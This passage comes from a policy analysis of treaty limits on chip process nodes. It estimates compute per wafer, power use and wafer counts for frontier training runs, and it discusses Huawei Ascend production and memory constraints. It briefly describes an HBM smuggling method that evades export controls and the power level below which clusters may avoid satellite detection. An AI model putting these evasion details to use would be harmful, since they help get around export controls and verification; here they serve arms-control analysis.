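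Rubin's figure is slightly too high. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA moved the circuits for communicating with other chips onto separate small dies, and the table doesn't count the wafer area those dies use.

### Separating the node from the design

The next table splits the gain into its parts. Density is a chip's transistor count divided by its area. Dividing the chip's speed by its transistor count shows how much arithmetic the designers got from each transistor. Clock speed is the number of steps the circuits complete per second. The last column gives the energy per operation in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), calculated by dividing the chip's rated power by its peak speed.

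| Chip | Million transistors per mm² | TFLOP/s per billion transistors | Clock (GHz) | Energy per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M40 (28 nm) | 13 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 37 |
| P100 (16 nm) | 25 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 14 |
| V100 (12 nm) | 26 | 5.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| A100 (7 nm) | 66 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| H100 (5 nm class) | 98 | 12.4 | about 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Rubin (3 nm) | about 210 | 11.9 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The V100's "12 nm" process is a refinement of the P100's 16 nm process and raised transistor density by only 3%. Yet compute per wafer more than quadrupled, because NVIDIA added tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. An ordinary core multiplies two numbers and adds a third. A tensor core multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices and adds a third, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. With 640 tensor cores at 1.53 GHz, the V100 reaches 640 × 128 × 1.53 billion, or 125 trillion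 operations a second. Training a neural network consists mostly of matrix multiplication, so tensor cores speed up most of the work. According to NVIDIA, they add only modestly to the chip's area and power use.

From the V100 to the A100, by contrast, density and compute per wafer both rose by a factor of 2.5, while the arithmetic per transistor fell very slightly. NVIDIA redesigned the tensor cores, but it also used transistors for other things, including an on-chip cache nearly seven times as large. These two chips are the best single pair for showing what a ceiling at 16/14 nm would take away relative to 7 nm.

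NVIDIA attributes the H100's improvement over the A100 to 22% more processing blocks, twice as much 16-bit work per block per cycle, and a clock about 1.3 times as fast. Multiplying these gives 3.2, which matches the datasheets. The H100 has 1.48 times as many transistors as the A100. If the node accounts for all of the clock increase, it supplied a factor of roughly 1.9 (1.48 × 1.3), and design supplied the remaining factor of 1.65.

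Rubin does only twice as much 16-bit work per wafer as the H100, though its density is more than twice as high. NVIDIA chose to favour shorter number formats because developers increasingly train with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but need smaller circuits and less memory. Chu and colleagues find that Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell, its immediate predecessor, in 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic but only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit, because NVIDIA doubled the width of the tensor cores only for the shorter formats. In 8-bit arithmetic, a wafer of Rubins reaches 560 petaFLOP/s, against about 125 for the H100. A treaty limit based only on 16-bit speed would miss most of that gain.

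A low estimate of the node's contribution to the total gain is a factor of 11, counting only the increase in density between 28 nm and 3 nm implied by the pitches given earlier. A high estimate is a factor of 34, found by multiplying the actual increase in transistors per square millimetre from the M40 to Rubin (about 16-fold) by the increase in clock speed (2.1-fold). The high estimate overstates the node's contribution because part of the extra density comes from moving circuits off the main dies, and part of the extra speed comes from tolerating more heat. Rubin draws about three and a half times as much power per square millimetre as the M40 did.

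Compute per wafer doubled 7.7 times from 28 nm to 3 nm, and the node accounted for between 3.5 and 5 of those doublings, or 45–66%. The same method works for the other ceilings. The last column estimates what a designer could get today from a wafer at the older node, by dividing Rubin's 128 petaFLOP/s by the node's contribution.

| Ceiling | Gap between the old chip and Rubin | Part due to the node | Modern design at the old node (petaFLOP/s per wafer) |
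|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm (M40) | 209 times | 11–34 times | 4–12 |
| 16/14 nm (V100) | 16 times | 6–13 times | 10–23 |
| 7 nm (A100) | 6.6 times | 2–5 times | 24–58 |

The top of the 7 nm range is hard to believe because it nearly equals the figure for the H100. Even if that top value is wrong, judging a 28 nm ceiling by the chips that NVIDIA sold at 28 nm would overestimate the ceiling's effect by a factor of 6 to 19.

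The first accelerator from Groq, an American chip company, is made on a 14 nm process and has a die of about 725 mm² and a peak 16-bit speed of about 188 TFLOP/s. A wafer would hold 72 of these chips and do 13.5 petaFLOP/s, 1.7 times as much as a wafer of V100s on a comparable process. Groq achieved this partly by leaving out parts that a more flexible chip needs, such as high-bandwidth memory. The chip keeps its data in about 230 megabytes of on-die memory, so even a medium-sized model has to be spread over hundreds of chips. Groq designed it to run trained models, and it would be awkward to use for training. Its compute per wafer still falls within the estimated range for a modern design at that node, which gives the estimate some support.

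### Electricity

Chips made on old nodes also use more energy per operation, which the owner pays for every hour the chip runs. Energy per operation fell by a factor of about 64 from the M40 to Rubin, again mostly because of design. The change from 32-bit arithmetic on the P100 to tensor cores on the V100, at nearly the same node, cut it by a factor of about 12, which leaves a factor of a little over five for everything else. Some of that remainder also came from design, but TSMC's claimed 65% power saving from 16 nm to 7 nm is larger than the saving from the V100 to the A100, so five is a fair middle estimate of the node's contribution.

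A modern 28 nm chip would then use about 3 picojoules per operation. At the speeds estimated above, an 800 mm² die would draw about 200 to 560 watts, which ordinary data-centre cooling can handle.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance per watt of leading systems improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because of better chips. At that rate, a fivefold penalty equals losing five to six years of progress.

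The best-known cost model for older nodes comes from a 2020 paper by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET's *AI Chips* concluded that using older AI chips or general-purpose chips for the same application can cost tens to thousands of times more. Buteau's *Compute Is Not a Commodity* cites an estimate that trailing-node AI chips cost roughly 33 times as much as leading-node ones, counting both production and electricity. He adds that electricity can cost more than production, especially at older nodes.

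On production cost alone, the newest node, 5 nm, had no advantage over 7 nm. CSET's *Analysts Believe That a Single TSMC 5nm Wafer Costs $17,000* gives a modelled price of $9,346 for a 7 nm wafer and $16,988 for a 5 nm wafer, and prices of $233 and $238 for a large chip at the two nodes. Dividing wafer price by chip price gives about 40 chips per wafer at 7 nm and 71 at 5 nm, so the model appears to compare chips with the same number of transistors. The 5 nm wafer held about 1.8 times as many chips but also cost about 1.8 times as much.

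The savings therefore came from lower running costs. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an A100 running at full power all year uses about $280 of electricity. Matching its peak speed takes two and a half V100s, which use $525. The difference of $245 a year is slightly more than the model's price for a 7 nm die.

Owners pay far more than the foundry's price, because they also pay for memory, packaging, networking and NVIDIA's profit margin. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) estimates the full cost of ownership at $3.57 an hour for a Rubin and $1.84 for a chip in the GB200, the first large Blackwell system. NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt facility can hold 40,000 Rubins, or 2.5 kilowatts each including supporting equipment. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 20 cents an hour for each Rubin, less than 6% of its full cost of ownership.

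By those costs, the newest node now offers little benefit for 16-bit arithmetic. An hour of 16-bit arithmetic at one petaFLOP/s costs about 89 cents on Rubin and 74 cents on the GB200. In 8-bit, it costs 20 cents on Rubin and 37 cents on the GB200. A commercial developer that trained only in 16-bit would have little reason to leave the 5 nm class.

A state under a ceiling could make its chips at cost, in fabs that have already paid for their equipment, so electricity would be a larger part of the bill. The total would still not be prohibitive, as the example of a training run shows.

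### How many wafers does a training run need?

Take a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 20 times the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues and nearly seven times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. Suppose that the developer wants to finish in 90 days and that the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, since they spend part of their time waiting for data. Then:

1. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so the cluster must do 2.57 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second.
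2. At 40% utilization, its peak speed must be 6.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 6,430 petaFLOP/s.
3. Dividing by 312 TFLOP/s gives 20,600 A100s.
4. At 62 per wafer, those come from 332 wafers.

A fab as large as TSMC's 7 nm operation, which made more than 100,000 wafers a month, would process 332 wafers in about two and a half hours. If only 30% of the dies worked, the fab would need 1,100 wafers and eight hours to make the same number of working dies.

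According to NVIDIA, training Megatron-Turing NLG, an older language model, took 2,048 A100s eight weeks. Those chips fit on 33 wafers. At 40% utilization, they would have done about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, slightly more than the draft treaty would allow.

A frontier run in 2026 is much bigger. NVIDIA illustrates Rubin's performance with a model of 10 trillion parameters trained on 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. NVIDIA does not give the number of active parameters, but if one in ten is active, the run needs 6 × 10¹² × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and if one in twenty is, half that.

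The table covers both runs, each over 90 days at 40% utilization and before yield loss. Power is for the accelerators only.

| Chip | Chips for 2 × 10²⁵ | Wafers | Power (MW) | Wafers for 6 × 10²⁶ | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M40 (28 nm) | 946,000 | 10,500 | 236 | 315,000 | 7,100 |
| P100 (16 nm) | 303,000 | 3,450 | 91 | 103,000 | 2,730 |
| V100 (12 nm) | 51,400 | 820 | 15 | 24,500 | 460 |
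| A100 (7 nm) | 20,600 | 330 | 8 | 10,000 | 250 |
| H100 (5 nm class) | 6,500 | 100 | 5 | 3,100 | 140 |
| Rubin (3 nm) | 1,600 | 50 | 4 | 1,500 | 110 |
| Modern design at 28 nm | varies | 550–1,700 | about 20 | 16,000–51,000 | about 600 |

A large chipmaking state could produce any of these wafer counts. A 100,000-wafer fab could make the V100s for the frontier run in about a week, or chips of a modern 28 nm design in five days to a little over two weeks. Even M40s, which nobody would choose today, would take it just over three months. If they made nothing else, SMIC's advanced lines, at about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, could make the A100-class chips for the run in five days with perfect yield, or in about 17 days at 30% yield.

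A process-node ceiling alone does not prevent any particular training run. It increases the number of wafers each run needs, which matters mainly if the treaty also limits the supply of wafers.

Power is a more serious obstacle than wafers. In March 2025 the largest AI supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts. A frontier run on modern 28 nm chips would need about twice that for the accelerators alone, and on M40s it would need 7.1 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* expects the leading system of June 2030 to need 9 gigawatts if past growth continues, and treats power as the hardest requirement to meet. A state that could build such a site for modern chips could also build one for old chips, but would get far less computing from it.

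Higher power consumption would also push more secret clusters above about 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites reliably find them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Including cooling and other equipment, finishing the smaller run in 90 days would take about 7 megawatts on H100s, 12 on A100s, 22 on V100s and nearly 30 on modern 28 nm chips. A ceiling at 7 nm or an older node would therefore put the run above that threshold. The advantage is modest, because the developer could stay hidden by using a smaller cluster for a year, but a simple count of wafers leaves it out.

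*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an Epoch AI analysis of why training runs have grown. Larger numbers of chips explain about 40% of the growth, longer runs about 33% and better chips about 27%. A node ceiling would limit only part of the contribution from better chips, because designers would keep improving chips at the permitted node.

### Memory, networks and running the model

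The table counts only the wafers for logic dies. Each A100 also has five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each with eight memory dies, so 20,600 A100s need about 824,000 memory dies. If each die is about 100 mm², roughly 640 fit on a wafer, and the memory takes nearly 1,300 wafers, about four times as many as the logic. Memory could easily be the tighter limit. A state under a node ceiling on logic chips could still pair an old-node processor with the newest memory, unless the treaty restricted memory as well.

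Large numbers of slow chips are harder to coordinate, even though a V100 has more link bandwidth per operation than an H100 (300 gigabytes a second for 125 TFLOP/s). A cluster of 51,400 V100s needs many more switches and cables than one of 1,600 Rubins, and dividing a model among more chips increases the total data exchanged. If this reduced utilization from 40% to 20%, the number of wafers needed would double.

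Chips also break during training. Suppose each one fails once in five years on average. A cluster of 1,600 Rubins would then lose about one chip a day, a cluster of 51,400 V100s about 28 a day, and a cluster of 946,000 M40s about one every three minutes. The software can save its progress and restart after a failure, but on the M40 cluster it would have to work around dead chips without stopping the run, and the fab would have to supply about 5% more chips over the 90 days to replace them.

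Peak arithmetic speed can also understate what a newer system gains in practice. NVIDIA projects that Rubin can train the 10-trillion-parameter model in a month with a quarter as many chips as the GB200, though it is only 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.5 times as fast in shorter formats. Faster memory and networking would have to account for the rest. This is a vendor's projection, but it is plausible that the practical gain exceeds the gain in peak speed.

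The biggest omission is everything that happens after training, when the model's owner has to run it, perhaps for millions of users or as thousands of agents at once. A model generating text one token at a time has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Rubin's memory is 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell's. Ibarra and colleagues analysed early tests that the cloud company CoreWeave ran on a pre-production Rubin system with an older model, DeepSeek R1. Rubin produced about twice as much text per megawatt as the GB300, an improved Blackwell system, at speeds up to 100 tokens a second for each user. It produced about four times as much at 200 tokens a second, and the GB300 could not serve the model at 350.

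Little of that difference comes from the move to 3 nm. NVIDIA reported in its marketing that Rubin had a tenfold advantage over Blackwell's 2025 results at 150 tokens a second. Ibarra and colleagues object that Blackwell's software has improved a great deal since then, and the gap in their own comparison is much smaller. Under a ceiling, owners of older chips would continue to get such software improvements without needing new wafers.

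## Huawei's Ascend: more chips in place of better ones

Since export controls cut it off from TSMC in late 2020, Huawei has tried to make up for weaker chips with quantity. It puts more silicon in each Ascend accelerator, connects more accelerators in each cluster, and builds as many as it can. Its clusters can do more arithmetic than NVIDIA's, though they use far more electricity. Huawei's total output is still small, mainly because it can't get enough memory.

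### From the 910B to the 950

The Ascend 910B has one large compute die, and the 910C has two. The 2026 generation, the 950, comes in two versions. The 950PR is for prefill, when a model reads a user's request. The 950DT is for training and for decoding, when the model writes its answer one token at a time.

The table combines figures from Epoch AI with Huawei's specifications. The 910C's speed is the total speed of a CloudMatrix cluster divided by the cluster's 384 chips, and the 910B's speed is half the 910C's.

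| | 910B | 910C | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 1 × about 665 mm² | 2 × about 665 mm² | 2 × about 400 mm² | 2 × about 400 mm² |
| Process | 7 nm class (TSMC or SMIC) | 7 nm class (TSMC or SMIC) | SMIC N+3, according to Epoch AI | SMIC N+3, according to Epoch AI |
| 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | about 390 | about 780 | about 550 | about 550 |
| 8-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | no native mode | no native mode | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
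| Memory (GB) | 64 | 128 | 128 | 96 or 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | about 1.6 | about 3.2 | 1.6 | 4 |

The 950 is slower than the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic. Huawei cut the compute area by 40% and designed the chip for shorter number formats, as NVIDIA did with Rubin. Even in 8-bit arithmetic, the 950 is only about half as fast as the H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022.

A wafer holds about 80 of the 665 mm² dies, enough for 40 910Cs at two dies each. With no defects, those 40 chips would together perform about 31 petaFLOP/s. That is within the 24–58 petaFLOP/s estimated earlier for a modern design on a 7 nm wafer, and well above the 19 petaFLOP/s from a wafer of NVIDIA A100s.

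Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, reaching four times the 950's speed in late 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to add only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the gain would have to come from larger dies or more dies per package. A 7 nm ceiling would still allow both. But adding dies makes each chip faster without getting more compute from each wafer, so Huawei would also need more wafers.

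### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei's first large test of this approach was CloudMatrix 384, a cluster of 384 910Cs. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares it with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which connects 72 Blackwell chips in one rack. TechRadar's *No Nvidia?* gives the NVIDIA system's speed. The only absolute power figure, a weak one, comes from the website besthub.dev, which credits SemiAnalysis. The remaining figures are calculated from the ratios in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*.

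| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (petaFLOP/s) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Speed per accelerator (TFLOP/s) | 780 | 2,500 | 0.3 |
| High-bandwidth memory (TB) | 49 | about 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | about 1,230 | about 580 | 2.1 |
| Power (kW) | about 500 | about 120 | 4.1 |
| Energy per operation (pJ) | about 1.7 | about 0.7 | 2.5 |

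Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* reports that Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much energy per computation as Nvidia's, but dividing the power ratio by the speed ratio gives about 2.5.

Twelve of the cluster's 16 racks hold 32 accelerators each, and the other four hold network switches. Copper cables can't carry the signals across so many racks, so Huawei used 6,912 optical transceivers, 18 for every accelerator. Patel and colleagues recall that NVIDIA announced a similar optical system with 256 chips in 2022, then dropped it because it was too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei was less able than NVIDIA to wait for better chips.

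The extra electricity is affordable. NVIDIA systems matching CloudMatrix's speed would need about 200 kW, 300 kW less than CloudMatrix draws. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference costs Huawei's customers about $210,000 a year, while the accelerators alone would cost about $6.3 million at the 910C's September 2026 price. CNAS also considers energy use less of a concern for China, which it says is building new energy sources ten times faster than the United States.

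At the same 40% utilization, the earlier training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would need 22 CloudMatrix systems for 90 days, drawing about 11 megawatts. A frontier run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would need about 640 systems, with some 247,000 accelerators and 320 megawatts. Huawei makes enough chips in a year to attempt a run that large.

ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) describes Huawei's next system, which is much larger and joins up to 8,192 Ascend 950s, though the version Huawei planned to demonstrate in October had 1,024. The full system would be about 15 times as fast as CloudMatrix at 16-bit calculations.

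Huawei's network is less impressive than its chip count suggests. In NVIDIA's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all are transmitting. Huawei's system can't do this across thousands of chips. According to Epoch AI, it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system, so data travelling between distant chips shares links that may be congested. Software can reduce congestion by keeping most traffic local, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well this works.

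### How many accelerators does Huawei make?

Huawei doesn't publish its output, and the outside estimates use different methods.

| Year | Estimate | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 accelerators, mostly 910Bs | SemiAnalysis | Its own supply-chain data |
| 2025 | 805,000 accelerators, including 653,000 910Cs | SemiAnalysis | Forecast made in September 2025 |
| 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs | Bloomberg | Implied by a plan to double output |
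| 2026 | 250,000–300,000 910Cs | SemiAnalysis | Chinese-made memory only |
| 2026 | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascends | Bloomberg | Unnamed people familiar with the plans |
| 2026 | 1.5 million accelerators | Epoch AI | Model of Huawei's memory supplies |

The widely repeated figure of 800,000 accelerators for 2025 matches SemiAnalysis's forecast. Epoch AI and the American Enterprise Institute also use it, but the three sources may not be independent. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* implies fewer than half as many 910Cs that year.

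The 1.6 million in Bloomberg's report are dies. At two per accelerator, they would make 800,000 accelerators, so the target for 2026 was no higher than the common estimate for 2025. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million accelerators would require about 3 million dies. Some of those could come from stock, but the figure is still hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's.

Much of the early Ascend output depended on TSMC. Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo, and received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies. At the 63% yield estimated earlier for large dies on a good process, 2.9 million dies would take about 58,000 wafers. That implies a price of roughly $8,700 per wafer, close to CSET's modelled price of $9,346 for a TSMC 7 nm wafer.

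Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the US government, TechInsights and others had found TSMC dies in every 910B and 910C they examined. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* reports a later teardown with the same result. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* showed photographs of a 910B die allegedly from SMIC, so SMIC probably made some. But the 800,000 accelerators of 2025 are weak evidence of what Chinese fabs can do on their own. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months.

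China's share of the world's AI compute is small by any of these estimates. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for NVIDIA. That is less than 4% of NVIDIA's output, and a smaller share of the world's, since Google and others also make accelerators. The American Enterprise Institute estimates China's capacity at 1–2% of the US-led chip industry's.

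*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, is more pessimistic about Chinese production. It estimates that the United States could permit exports of up to a million NVIDIA H200s, and that these would provide about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture in 2026. An H200 is as fast as an H100 in arithmetic, so this implies that China could make only about 250,000 H100 equivalents that year. IFP also estimates that the United States hosts roughly 75% of the world's AI compute. China's share of installed compute is probably larger than its share of production, because it owns many foreign chips.

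Huawei's small share of a very large total can still be dangerous. The frontier run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 195,000 H100s for 90 days, so the accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 could in principle support four such runs at once. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous training would have to consider Huawei's total output as well as how far it trails NVIDIA.

### How many wafers do 1.6 million dies need?

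The table converts Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies into wafers at yields of 20% and 40%, the working range given earlier for large accelerator dies. The last two rows apply the same defect densities to the 950's smaller dies. SMIC's capacity in 2026 is about 720,000 advanced wafers. A scanner makes 1.16 million exposures a year. Each wafer needs 60 exposures for the larger dies and 80 for the smaller ones, which are made on N+3.

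| Die size | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Wafers needed | Share of SMIC's capacity | Immersion scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² | 20% | 16 | 100,000 | 14% | about 5 |
| 665 mm² | 40% | 32 | 50,000 | 7% | about 3 |
| 400 mm² | 38% | 54 | 29,000 | 4% | about 2 |
| 400 mm² | 58% | 82 | 19,000 | 3% | 1 or 2 |

Even in the worst case, Huawei needs about five scanners, and Chinese companies acquired roughly 90 in 2024 alone, so lithography is clearly not limiting output to 1.6 million dies. Low yield makes each accelerator more expensive, but SMIC could compensate by giving Huawei more wafers, which would leave fewer for phone chips and other AI chip designers. Cambricon, one of those designers, is aiming for 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

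SemiAnalysis calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory. That would take 10 million dies, which at a 30% yield would use 58% of SMIC's advanced capacity. This would be feasible with a national effort. The chips would equal about 4 million H100s, or a sixth of NVIDIA's output that year.

Production time is also a constraint. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from wafer start to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes. By that estimate, extra wafers started in May would not become finished accelerators until around the following January.

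### Memory as the second limit

A 910C uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate HBM production.

The United States announced controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to SemiAnalysis. China's total reached 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips. A treaty that left weeks between announcing a limit and enforcing it would likely lead to similar stockpiling.

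In September 2025, SemiAnalysis predicted that Huawei's output would fall in 2026 once this stock ran out, because the Chinese memory maker CXMT could supply only about 2 million stacks. Epoch AI instead expects output to nearly double, using four sources of memory:

- 750,000 950PRs with memory that is probably not HBM
- 430,000 910Cs with memory from the 2024 stockpile
- 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM
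- 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM

Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as its own type of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones, partly because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the processor for HBM. Huawei uses the memory for prefill, which needs a lot of arithmetic and less bandwidth, although SemiAnalysis had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models.

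The difference in memory bandwidth matters when a model generates text. If a model serving one user must read 100 GB of parameters for each token, the 950PR, at 1.6 TB/s, could produce at most 16 tokens a second, and the 950DT, at 4 TB/s, at most 40, although both chips do arithmetic at the same speed. Serving many users at once lets each read produce tokens for all of them, but the chip with slower memory remains at a disadvantage.

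By Epoch AI's figures, about 43% of the compute Huawei adds in 2026 depends on foreign HBM. The 950DTs with Chinese HBM account for only about 120,000 H100 equivalents. On their own, those chips would take nearly five months to finish the 90-day frontier run.

The shortage has raised prices. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT in September, up 20–50% from two months earlier. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000 and calculated that NVIDIA's B300 offers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the higher price, the B300 offers about six times as much.

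*HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Huawei's next flagship, the 960DT, will rely largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. One smuggler has packaging firms attach the memory to nearly useless processors, because under American rules a package's status depends on its processor. Workshops in China then melt the solder and remove the memory. Patel and colleagues described almost the same method in 2025, and SemiAnalysis later believed that the exposure had stopped it. The new account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so the size of the trade is unknown.

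### Would a memory ceiling bind harder?

A ceiling on the process node used for memory would probably do less than one might expect from the current shortage, because CXMT's main problem is not its DRAM process node. Ahmad and Wagner found that its latest process is roughly equivalent to what other makers call 1z, the third generation of 10 nm-class DRAM. CXMT is behind, but it makes this memory in volume.

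The 2 million stacks SemiAnalysis expected for 2026 would contain about 16 million memory dies. At 640 dies per wafer, CXMT would need 25,000 wafers, about a tenth of what it processes in a month. Even if only a quarter of the dies ended up in working stacks, it would use about 3% of its annual capacity. CXMT lacks the equipment to convert ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, and it lacks experience in drilling the vertical connections and stacking the dies without damaging them.

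An EUV ban would not stop other companies from making HBM either. According to IFP, SK Hynix and Micron each use the same DRAM node for the latest generation, HBM4, as for the previous one, HBM3E. Micron's node uses no EUV, while SK Hynix's uses it for a few layers. Without EUV, SK Hynix and Samsung would have to redesign their EUV layers with multipatterning and would lose some output.

A better treaty limit would restrict stacking or bandwidth, for example by capping the number of vertical connections per die or the rate at which a package can read its memory. This would slow down running large models more than a 7 nm logic ceiling does, and it would also slow training methods in which a model generates a lot of text. But it would slow prefill and ordinary training less, and designers could spread a model over more chips, each with its own slow memory.

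Memory is the tighter limit on Huawei for now, but by the end of the decade the process node will matter more. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and expects that to fall to 11 times by 2028 as CXMT expands. Over the same period, NVIDIA's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory is likely to grow from 2.7 to 9 times.

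Huawei is also working on its own memory. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in February 2027 the company will present a design with an interface twice as wide as HBM4's, but a conference paper does not show that anyone can make the memory in volume.

### Has N+3 worked for data-centre chips?

In March 2026, TechInsights judged N+3 unviable for large data-centre chips but said China might keep developing the process for reasons of national pride. Another TechInsights analysis, *The $100 Billion Question*, suggests that Chinese companies could achieve reasonable yields and large volumes by combining smaller dies with advanced packaging.

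Huawei seems to have taken that route with the Ascend 950. Epoch AI reports that the 950PR was in volume production by early 2026, and Reuters found it on sale for about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) gives the cloud service's launch dates as 30 September in China and 30 November in other countries.

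If Epoch AI is right that the 950's dies are made on N+3, TechInsights was too pessimistic, at least about dies of 400 mm². But no public teardown appears to have confirmed the process. TrendForce, a market research firm, described the older N+2 as the most stable and highest-yielding Chinese process, so Huawei would have had a reason to use it. Sales are also weak evidence of yield when customers have few alternatives.

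Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that Huawei has moved the launch of the 960DT forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. The chip will have 288 GB of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Stan quotes a Shenzhen broker who prices a unit of HBM3E at about $4,000. If each unit holds 36 GB, the memory for one 960DT would cost about $32,000, so an early launch may not mean large volumes.

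### Models trained and served on Ascend

In 2025 Huawei researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend processors. At six operations per parameter per token, that is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times the limit in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. If each processor was equivalent to a 910B, the run would have taken about three months at 40% utilization. Making the processors' dies would take about 100 wafers with no defects, or about 340 at a 30% yield.

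Huawei also trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend processors and reached 30% utilization. The Beijing developer Zhipu has said it trained its image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend hardware. Huawei and the cloud company SiliconFlow have used CloudMatrix 384 to serve DeepSeek-R1.

Huawei has an obvious interest in publicizing its successes, and other developers have had more trouble with Ascend chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to NVIDIA. That account is second-hand, but it suggests that the software was a serious obstacle, since Huawei's own teams were completing large runs on similar hardware. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western chips.

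None of these models is a clean test of chips made in China without EUV. The accelerators used to train Pangu Ultra may well have contained TSMC dies and Korean memory. SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei also used shell companies to obtain network switches and server processors from TSMC, including some made on a 5 nm process. Other Chinese developers can train on NVIDIA chips they have imported, smuggled or rented in foreign data centres, then serve the model on Ascend. The performance of Chinese models is therefore weak evidence about Chinese chipmaking, unless the developer says which chips it used for training and someone can establish where their dies came from.

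## Comparing the ceilings: compute left, warning time and civilian cost

Huawei has largely made up for its weaker chips by using more of them, and a state under a treaty ceiling could do the same. A ceiling might still be worthwhile if it made cheating easier to notice, or if a state that left the treaty would need a long time to return to better chips. Negotiators would have to weigh those benefits against the loss to everyone who uses advanced chips for something other than AI.

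The table compares the five ceilings. The compute figures repeat the earlier estimates for modern designs, with the 10 nm figure scaled by density. The times are rough estimates for a state that has run the better process before.

| Ceiling | Compute left (petaFLOP/s per wafer) | Time to climb back | Civilian products lost | Ease of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at today's frontier | about 128 | Not applicable; the next node takes 2 years or more | Future improvements only | Moderate, because inspectors must also monitor research |
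| Ban on EUV | 24–58 | 8–11 months if the machines stand idle; years if owners scrap them | Newest phone, PC and server processors; some DRAM output | Easy in declared fabs, hard from finished chips |
| Ban on 7 nm that permits 10 nm | about 20–48 | 9–12 months | The same, plus 7 nm-class processors | Hard, because the two classes are so similar |
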